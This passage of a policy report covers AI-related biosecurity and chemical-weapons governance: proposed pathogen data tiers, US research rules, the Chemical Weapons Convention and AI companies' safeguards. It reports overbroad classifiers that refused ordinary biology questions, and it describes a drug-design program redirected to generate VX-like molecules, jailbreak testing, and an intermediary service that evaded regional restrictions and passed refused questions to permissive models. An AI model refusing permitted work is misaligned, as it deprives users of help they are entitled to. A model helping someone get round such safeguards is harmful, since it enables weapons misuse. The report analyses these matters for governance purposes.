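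The results show that training data affect what a tool can do, but that leaving data out gives little lasting protection when both the tool's weights and the missing data are public. A similar problem arises when developers filter the training text of general language models. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the control should apply earlier, before the most worrying kinds of new data become available to every developer. However, *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports some experts' view that withholding pathogen data might not limit dangerous capabilities very much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

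### Five levels of pathogen data

Under the proposal, a dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
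| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Logs, limits on download rates, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | The above, with hardware keys and hidden marks that help to trace a leak |
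| BDL-3 | What affects the transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or drug resistance of viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use | The above, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening | The above, with facial recognition and a record of where the data came from |

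The largest practical change comes at BDL-3. At the lower levels, the safeguards mainly govern data that approved users can take away. From BDL-3, the data stay in a trusted research environment, a set of locked servers where researchers run their code. Someone checks the results before they leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England's OpenSAFELY and with American COVID-19 records, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have not handled large AI training runs. A researcher who trained a model on highly hazardous data there could not take the weights out, and so could not publish the full model.

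Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of specialists in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Its rules would specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. They would apply only to newly created data but would bind all scientists, including those without federal funding, whom the November 2026 policy on DNA orders does not cover. If Congress were slow to act, funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could write a first version for the researchers they fund. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's lead authors, testified to Congress in December 2025. Pannu (2025) asked it to have the White House science office formalise targeted controls on biological data and to let CAISI define the narrow group of biological models that pose a risk to society.

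### One dataset under the proposal

Suppose a university laboratory wants to measure how mutations in a human virus affect the antibodies that people develop against it. The results could help a vaccine maker choose which strain to target. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would enter the virus family, the properties the laboratory plans to measure and the amount of data it plans to collect into a simple classification tool supplied by the Board.

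The virus's genome sequence alone would probably belong at BDL-1. This project also records which changes help the virus evade immunity, so its data would probably belong at BDL-3. The data would move to BDL-4 if the virus came from a family with pandemic potential and the data covered variants that evade immunity better than known natural strains.

A committee at the university or in the region would review the scientist's choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the laboratory could appeal to an independent body. The Board would review the most worrying types of experiment. Government review would come well before publication, while the laboratory could still change its plans. Once the data existed, the laboratory would place them in a trusted research environment, probably a shared one built with public money. A vaccine company could apply to use them there and take away checked results, such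 as summary statistics, but not the records. If the virus caused a major outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions.

The choice between the top two levels depends on whether any variant will surpass the natural strains, but that may not be known before the experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the Board to replace the phrase with objective rules, which would be the hardest part of its work.

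They also call the classification a "set of hypotheses" that needs testing. One is that a model's abilities closely follow the information in its training data. Another is that functional data, which record what a genetic change does, matter more than sequences alone. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, also describes the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models.

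The test on Evo 2 does not fit the second hypothesis well. Viral sequences alone, which belong at BDL-1, improved the model's predictions of immune escape, an ability the proposal associates with BDL-3. If other models show the same effect, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from large amounts of sequence data, and call for systematic tests that add or remove particular datasets.

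Some of the safeguards are unproven too. A hidden mark in a dataset may not survive editing or laboratory work, and it may be impossible to mask sensitive data from the people who analyse them.

### The American research policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or making a vaccine less effective, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent federal body must review projects that might have such results before an agency funds them. The policy also bars funding for research abroad that involves "entities of concern" (certain countries, institutions and individuals).

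The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. It applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make the agent. A federally funded group may therefore train a model on viral data and use it to produce designs, but it will not get funding to build a design that meets the definition of dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasises that the government chose to monitor AI in biology rather than ban its use. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor the field, but the policy gives that group no power over developers.

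Biosecurity specialists had asked for more. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged Congress to extend the oversight of dangerous research to computer-based work and the private sector. Rivera wanted the government to define a narrow category of computer-based pathogen research and require a review before the research is funded and another before the resulting tool is released. The 2024 policy, which the new one replaces, contained only voluntary guidance on such work.

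The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless field, and a line between designing and making is easy to understand. But it leaves developers of design tools without a federal duty of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November policy on DNA orders places its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools. Both policies therefore depend on someone stopping a dangerous design when it is about to be made.

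The July policy leaves control of publication mainly to researchers and their institutions. A scientist whose project might produce dangerous results must agree a plan to reduce the risk, which can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. A funder can make a grant conditional on limits to what the scientist reveals. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and journals "could consider" stricter review than usual. The policy creates no office to approve papers. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness agency, the policy is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish. But the penalties are similar to those in the policy on DNA orders, so many scientists will probably withhold more than the policy requires.

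Several parts of the policy are still taking effect. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that research NIH suspended in 2025 as potentially dangerous stays suspended until the agencies have finished their guidance and review arrangements. Infectious disease and biosafety experts warn in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

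### The bills that OpenAI endorsed

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. According to *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company believes the bills will help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. The report does not explain how each bill would do so.

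The Congressional Research Service's description of one Senate bill, S. 4069, closely matches the title of the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. The bill would direct NIST to set definitions, standards and frameworks so that certain biological datasets are ready for use in AI models. This would mainly make the data more useful to developers rather than restrict it.

Such standards could still help with security, because access rules are easier to apply when laboratories label their data in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues expect standardisation and control to support each other. Rivera also wants the government to pay for central, well-organised datasets, with tiered access to the dangerous ones. Without those tiers, a standards bill would also improve the data available for building harmful models. An AI company would benefit from the better data with or without tiers. Like the screening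 bills, all three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before January 2027.

### The case for open data

The data that the proposal would restrict most tightly are also among the most useful to medicine. Vaccine developers need to know which mutations evade immunity, and drug developers need to know which ones cause resistance. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits larger shared collections of data with helping to develop medical countermeasures for future pandemics.

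*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia commentator, notes that scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. To avoid delaying it, an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps before the panel's first meeting. The commentator supports the data levels but wants an exception for outbreaks that would apply without a committee decision.

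Disease surveillance also depends on sharing data. The WHO considers the exchange of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and for tracking endemic diseases and antimicrobial resistance. Countries benefit unequally from it, and restrictions could make the inequality worse. Rivera warns that well-funded or established researchers could get around limits by producing their own datasets or obtaining privileged access. A laboratory in a poorer country might contribute samples to a database and then lack the accreditation to use it.

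Much of the relevant material is also already public. Large databases hold viral genomes that people have copied many times, and no new rule can recall the copies. A dataset that one country restricts may be openly available in another. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

Scientists also have reason to distrust those who control access to data. NIH committees can take months to decide on a request for human genetic data, and researchers complain that the decisions are arbitrary and hard to appeal.

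Supporters reply first that the restrictions would be narrow. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which accompanies an interview with Pannu, estimates that they would cover 1% of data, the portion that links pathogen sequences to dangerous properties. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) also reports that the researchers want most biological data to stay open. The restrictions would still have some effect on routine surveillance, because new genomes of human viruses would come under BDL-1. Its logs and download limits would not shut out public health laboratories, but they could slow comparisons of very large numbers of genomes.

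Although some pathogen data are already public, the most dangerous datasets may not exist yet. Producing functional data takes far more money and expertise than copying a published model, so a rule on new data could still affect the data used to train future tools. That advantage may shrink as automated remote laboratories make such data easier to generate. This strengthens the case for acting early, but it also means that a regulator would have more producers to supervise.

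Better administration could resolve many of the complaints about delay. NIH's All of Us programme, which links people's genomes with their medical histories, is one model. A university takes responsibility for its researchers, who must each complete training and pass an exam. They request access only once but must describe each new project. Guaranteed deadlines and appeals would also help. An exception for outbreaks is harder to write, because a trigger that works without a committee must still define an outbreak before anyone knows how serious it is.

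Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controls on data could protect open tools. If people cannot easily obtain the data needed to make a published model dangerous, there is less reason to stop its developer from releasing the weights. For most academic biologists, losing free access to a small class of virus data would matter less than losing the freedom to publish and adapt their tools. This trade-off is worse for virologists, who need those data, and for laboratories that cannot afford the secure environments. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared environment and suggest that usage fees could help cover its running costs. Laboratories in poorer countries would find those fees hardest to pay.

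## Chemical weapons and the control of precursors

The best-known demonstration that someone could use a design tool to cause harm came from chemistry. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked a small American drug-discovery company to speak at a conference about how its technology might be misused. The company's scientists had never considered the question. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes the demonstration they ran in response.

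The company already had a program that invents molecules and scores them as possible medicines. The program normally lowers a molecule's score if a second model predicts that it is toxic. For the experiment, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, and the toxicity model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

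Nobody synthesised or tested these 40,000 molecules. Their toxicity is predicted, and toxicity models are least reliable for molecules unlike those in their training data. The experiment didn't show that anyone could make, store or spread the new compounds. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not how toxic the structures are. Some writers have missed this distinction. Chaudhry and Klein, for example, wrote in 2024 that such systems could generate "thousands of novel chemical weapons".

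Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This argument is good when applied to a lone poisoner, who would gain little from a list of untested molecules, but weaker when applied to a state or a well-equipped group that wants an agent that inspectors and detectors would not identify.

The 2022 program only proposed molecules, but newer tools also help make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against these weapons, had 15 specialists study the subject in 2025. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes software that plans a synthesis by suggesting the steps, ingredients and conditions, which used to require long experience. Some of these programs are free to download, and some online services do little or nothing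 to check who their users are. Customers can also submit experiments over the internet to cloud laboratories, where robots carry them out. A RAND study identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories.

The specialists expect these tools to reduce the expertise needed to make a chemical weapon, though automated laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research. It is uncertain how much the tools help beginners, and no trial comparable to the 2025 laboratory study in biology appears to have tested novices at chemistry.

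### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Members may not develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must make these acts crimes for people on their territory. They also had to destroy their stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last declared one in July 2023.

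The definition of a chemical weapon is deliberately broad. It covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a waterworks can legally hold chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb.

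Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals to check first.

| Schedule | What it lists | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin and VX, and close precursors, with little or no other use | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
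| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial uses | Declarations and inspections above set quantities, no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene | Declarations and inspections above higher quantities, end-use certificates for sales to non-members |

Members regularly declare the relevant factories and trade to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit sites to check these declarations. Members must also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors may visit those too. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, although none is known to have done so.

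The declarations are hard to use. According to the OPCW specialists, nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit them use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and a declaration can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type in the data by hand, so the organisation lacks the structured records it needs to spot anomalies efficiently, such as an export that the importing country never declared.

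This system was built to find state programmes. The quantities that trigger a declaration suit factories, and a person working in a rented room would normally handle less. To stop individuals, the convention relies on each member's police, customs officers and chemical suppliers.

### Molecules that are on no list

A schedule identifies a chemical by its structure, which design software can change. The OPCW specialists write that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Some entries in Schedule 1 cover whole families of molecules, so a close variant of a known nerve agent may already be on the list, but a more distant one would not be.

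Lists of controlled chemicals were slow to change even before AI. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, and Dawn Sturgess died. Novichoks were not added to Schedule 1 until 2020, when it gained four new entries. Public information about these chemicals is still so scarce that the OPCW struggles to choose the right detectors and protective equipment.

The convention's general ban also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules, because it depends on a chemical's intended use. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accuses Russia of the Novichok attack and says that Russia "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies both accusations. Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules, but poisoning someone with it would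 still violate the convention, as would poisoning someone with a new molecule designed with a computer.

In practice, though, customs officers can check a chemical's name against a list but usually have no way to check its intended use. An unlisted molecule may therefore pass through a port or a supplier's order system unnoticed, and the general ban then helps mainly with prosecution afterwards. Adding thousands of predicted molecules to the schedules would be a poor remedy, because it would burden drug and pesticide makers with declarations about compounds that may not be toxic, and it would publish a catalogue of suspected poisons.

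The specialists suggest that the OPCW use the same kind of software to explore the relatives of known agents, predict which are dangerous, and calculate how each would appear to a detector. Inspectors could then recognise a new agent the first time someone used it. Laboratories would have to check the predictions against reference standards. The results would be sensitive, and the OPCW would have to decide who could see them.

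### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. In October 2024 the organisation and Morocco held a larger conference on AI, attended by 190 people from 46 member states. According to OPCW (2025), participants also stressed that all regions should have access to AI's benefits and that developing countries should get help in carrying out the convention. The 15 specialists worked through 2025, and the organisation published their report in March 2026.

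Half of their 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own operations. They want software that digitises declarations, with human experts approving every record, a secure chatbot, better training simulations and staff who understand AI. On misuse, they propose that the OPCW keep a list of companies and projects that offer synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to those open to the public without identity checks, and inform those listed of the risks. The OPCW would also draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual query patterns or purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

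All of this relies on persuasion. The specialists acknowledge that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though they think it could contribute to certification standards. Its member states could expand that mandate, but the organisation has other urgent work, including the allegations against Russia and the remains of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

In its 2026 report to the United Nations, the OPCW says that some of its courses now cover AI and other new technologies, and that it has held its first joint training with the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. OPCW members met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026, with changes to the 2027 budget on the agenda, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. That budget will affect how many of the recommendations the OPCW can carry out. Britain wants members to update inspections and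 declarations in light of new technology, including at the Chemical Weapons Convention's next review conference in 2028.

### Checks on buyers, data and model answers

The fullest set of American proposals is in a report that President Biden requested in his 2023 order on AI. The Department of Homeland Security finished it in April 2024 and published it some weeks later. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* (2024) describes its main recommendations, which include identity checks on customers for high-risk tools and services, extra credentials for users of hazardous scientific databases, and common standards for what counts as an "unacceptably dangerous" answer from a language model. The recommendations were not binding, and President Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

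Identity checks matter most at custom-synthesis firms, which make molecules to order. When a customer requests a compound nobody has described before, the firm can compare the structure with the schedules and run a toxicity prediction, but a high score is weak evidence of harmful intent, since many cancer drugs and pesticides are also toxic. The firm learns more by checking who the customer is, whether the laboratory exists and whether the quantity fits the stated project. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had bought its chemicals through front companies, so a check has to go beyond a company name and a bank account.

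Chaudhry and Klein want such checks to be compulsory. The OPCW specialists would extend them to software, requiring users to prove their identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose before getting access to advanced synthesis planning. This could work for online services, but not for programs that people have already downloaded.

Wider controls on precursors would add to an uneven set of existing rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules cover some precursors. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates export controls on a longer list, so companies need a licence to ship those chemicals abroad. Domestic sales depend on national law, and the United States has fewer rules than it did a few years ago. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and sabotage and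 to check staff against a terrorism watch list. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023 and does not appear to have restored it by early December 2026. The agency that ran the programme can still advise companies, but they do not have to follow its advice.

A longer list would also affect more ordinary trade. Many precursors are industrial chemicals that factories buy by the tonne for plastics, dyes or medicines. Licensing every small sale would be expensive, while a high threshold would miss the amounts a small group needs. Having sellers report suspicious purchases costs less, but it works only if they know what to look for and the police follow up.

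Requiring credentials for databases resembles the proposed data levels for pathogens but looks harder to apply. The 2022 experiment used public data, and much toxicity data is public because doctors, factory workers and pesticide regulators need it. The Homeland Security report recommends criteria for excluding or protecting only the most sensitive chemical and biological data. As with pathogens, such a rule would work better for new data than for data people have already copied.

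Standards for which answers are too dangerous would give all AI companies the same limits to follow. The department proposed sets of test questions with thresholds for unacceptable responses, but FedScoop found it unclear what that would involve. Government experts would be well suited to write the questions because they know which details matter and can use classified information. Mary Ellen Callahan, the official whose office produced the report, said of the companies, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job." The experts would have to keep revising the standards and allow for chemistry teachers and emergency doctors, who also ask how poisons work.

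### Why chemistry has no equivalent of DNA screening

A DNA supplier receives the whole sequence that a customer wants and can compare it with sequences of concern before making it. Chemical sellers can rarely make a similar check, because chemists can often make the same molecule by several routes from different ingredients, and each seller sees an order for one common product. There are also far more sellers and resellers of chemicals than suppliers of synthetic DNA. A custom-synthesis firm knows which finished molecule it is making and can check it, but a buyer avoids that check by ordering ordinary ingredients elsewhere.

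Controls on chemical weapons, however, have two advantages over controls on biological weapons. Chemicals do not reproduce, so someone who wants to harm many people needs a large quantity, and sellers can notice unusual quantities. The ban on chemical weapons also has an inspectorate, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

A customer who sends instructions to an automated cloud laboratory may never buy a precursor or a piece of equipment, so the OPCW specialists warn that monitoring purchases may reveal only part of what is going on. But the company running the laboratory sees the entire procedure. It can check the customer, keep records and refuse suspicious work, much as a DNA supplier can. Few such companies are operating, so a rule for them would be easier to introduce now than after the business has spread.

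### How much AI companies publish about chemical tests

Tests by AI companies could show how much their models help with chemical weapons, but few of the results are public. In the opinion article *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) charges that companies publish tests of whether their models could help someone start a pandemic but do not usually say whether the same models could assist a chemical attack.

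Sofi does not compare the companies' documents one by one, so the article alone does not establish how large the difference is. The best-known uplift studies are consistent with Sofi's claim, since OpenAI's test of GPT-4, RAND's comparison of attack plans and Active Site's laboratory trial were all about biology. Company thresholds often put chemical and biological weapons in one category, so a company can test mostly biology and report on the whole category, which makes the difference harder to see.

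Companies have a good reason to put biology first, since a contagious agent could do far more harm than a chemical one. They also have a reason to withhold detailed results, which an attacker could use to learn which questions a model answers well. And a company may test more than it publishes. Sofi reports that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives with at least five years' relevant experience, and that OpenAI reportedly sought someone for a similar job. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed its chemical tests or was never tested.

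Chaudhry and Klein want tests for chemical weapons, and also minimum audits of general-purpose models before release. Sofi would make companies submit their results to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. Confidential submission would address the worry about helping attackers, and the body could see whether a company had tested chemistry at all. The OPCW has much of the necessary expertise, but it cannot compel a company to hand over its results or to consult it before releasing a model. Governments could require this in national law and have their own specialists review the results, without waiting for 193 states to agree on a new mandate.

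## How AI companies screen users and requests

AI companies can act earlier than DNA suppliers or customs officers, because they see what people ask before anyone orders anything. Anthropic acted at this stage in June 2026 by releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone but passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer restrictions, and only vetted partners could use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons and reports its tests of both.

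### The danger levels

Anthropic wrote its own rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI wrote its own in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. The OpenAI definitions below come from the April 2025 version of its framework.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Runs classifiers, controls who is exempt from them, pays people who find ways around them, protects the weights from theft |
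| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the scarce specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Adds broader classifiers and vetted access, as it did for Mythos 5 although it judged the model below this level |
| OpenAI High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Puts safeguards in place before release |
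| OpenAI Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention | Puts safeguards in place during development as well |

To assign a model to a level, Anthropic mainly tests a version without trained refusals, because refusals could hide what the model can do. Specialists try to get its help with each stage of making a weapon, and the company also runs uplift trials and automated tests of narrower skills. Staff then write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

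Both companies apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has reached the lower level. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 has CB-1 capabilities, so it treats the model as if it does. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, its first product with High safeguards for biology.

### The findings for Mythos 5 and later models

The most worrying result for Mythos 5 came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average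 of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2, since that level depends on whether a model can replace rare experts. But only six teams took part, and they produced plans, not laboratory results. In other tests the model was poor at coming up with open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

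Anthropic published separate results for chemistry, which Sofi had accused the industry of neglecting. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The first group got moderate uplift. Anthropic calls the difference significant, but with only ten people it is a rough indication at best. The model made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to check its work.

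Later models have not made the decision easier. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It also treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two models below the Mythos class, as having CB-1 capabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 is the stronger model of Sonnet 5.5's generation, so it presumably has at least the same capabilities.

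*Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest restricted model, suggests that Opus 5.5 is close to that class in ability. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. On this task, Opus 5.5 differs from the restricted models more in its safeguards than in its ability. However, designing such proteins is ordinary drug research, and the test doesn't measure the ability to make a weapon.

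### Refusals and classifiers

Companies start with the model itself. After it has learned from large amounts of text, they train it further to give the kinds of answers they want and to refuse requests for help with a weapon. This training works best against blunt requests, and less well against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and against people who divide a project into innocent-looking questions. Anyone who has the model's weights can also train it to stop refusing, so refusals are a poor defence for downloadable models.

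Safeguard classifiers add a check outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for which content to allow or block, and ask specialists inside and outside the company to comment on it. They prepare training examples based on the rules, train a smaller AI system on these examples, and check that it still catches harmful requests.

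When a classifier detects a blocked topic in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the app notifies the user. Businesses that build Fable 5 into their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked most requests about biology and chemistry. It was concerned that well-resourced people would seek help with dangerous research, which can look much like ordinary research. It was also concerned that the model had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

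Most evidence on how well such classifiers resist attack comes from cybersecurity, where Fable 5 uses the same kind of system. Outsiders offered rewards for success spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### An invented example of false alarms

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests, one in a million is dangerous, and its classifier detects 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

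| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,999,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |

The classifier misses one dangerous request but raises about a million false alarms, so only about one in 10,100 flagged requests is dangerous. Improving detection to 99.9% would catch about one more dangerous request on average, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would avoid flagging about 900,000 harmless requests.

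A second check on the flagged requests would reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would leave about 10,000 false alarms and still catch 98 dangerous requests. In practice the errors would be related, because two classifiers will often wrongly flag the same vaccine question.

Staff cannot read a million conversations, and if a company banned everyone whose request was flagged, almost all the banned users would be innocent. It is therefore sensible to send flagged requests to a weaker model. A student whose request is flagged still gets an answer, and a dangerous user loses access to the strongest model for flagged requests but can still use it for others.

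### Complaints about ordinary biology

Users immediately noticed how broad Fable 5's classifiers were. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and even "What are mitochondria" went to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier interrupted new programming sessions almost as soon as they began.

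The classifiers also made the model harder for outsiders to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that evaluators using Anthropic's programming tool had to search its logs to find out which of the two models had answered.

Anthropic had announced that its safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. That average understated the effect on biologists, since most of their sessions concern the blocked subject. The company said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology at first, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it introduced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology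 and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

OpenAI also admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. Both companies respond by vetting these researchers and then relaxing the safeguards for them.

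### Monitoring accounts

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss a project spread over weeks. Anthropic therefore keeps all conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, to look for patterns across requests. It promises to use the data only for safety and to log each time an employee views it. Some businesses object to leaving confidential research with a supplier, so Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the same automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

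In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company also found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in the five cases were working scientists, whereas most uplift trials study novices.

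*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the cases. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The researchers had reached Claude through an intermediary service that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed rejected questions to more permissive models from other developers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities.

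In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, but weaker Claude models still gave lower-quality help with the planning, analysis and writing. Anthropic later banned this account too.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic says it can't "assert that [the scientists] intended harm". Research on bird flu can help scientists recognise a natural strain that might cause a pandemic. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot judge whether it stopped a weapons programme or banned legitimate virologists. The company shared some findings with governments and other AI companies, which are better placed than the public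 to check them.

### Vetted access for life scientists

OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers how an applicant is governed and whether it has adequate biosafety and security controls. The applicant also declares on the application form that it has misconduct policies, channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders who might abuse their access.

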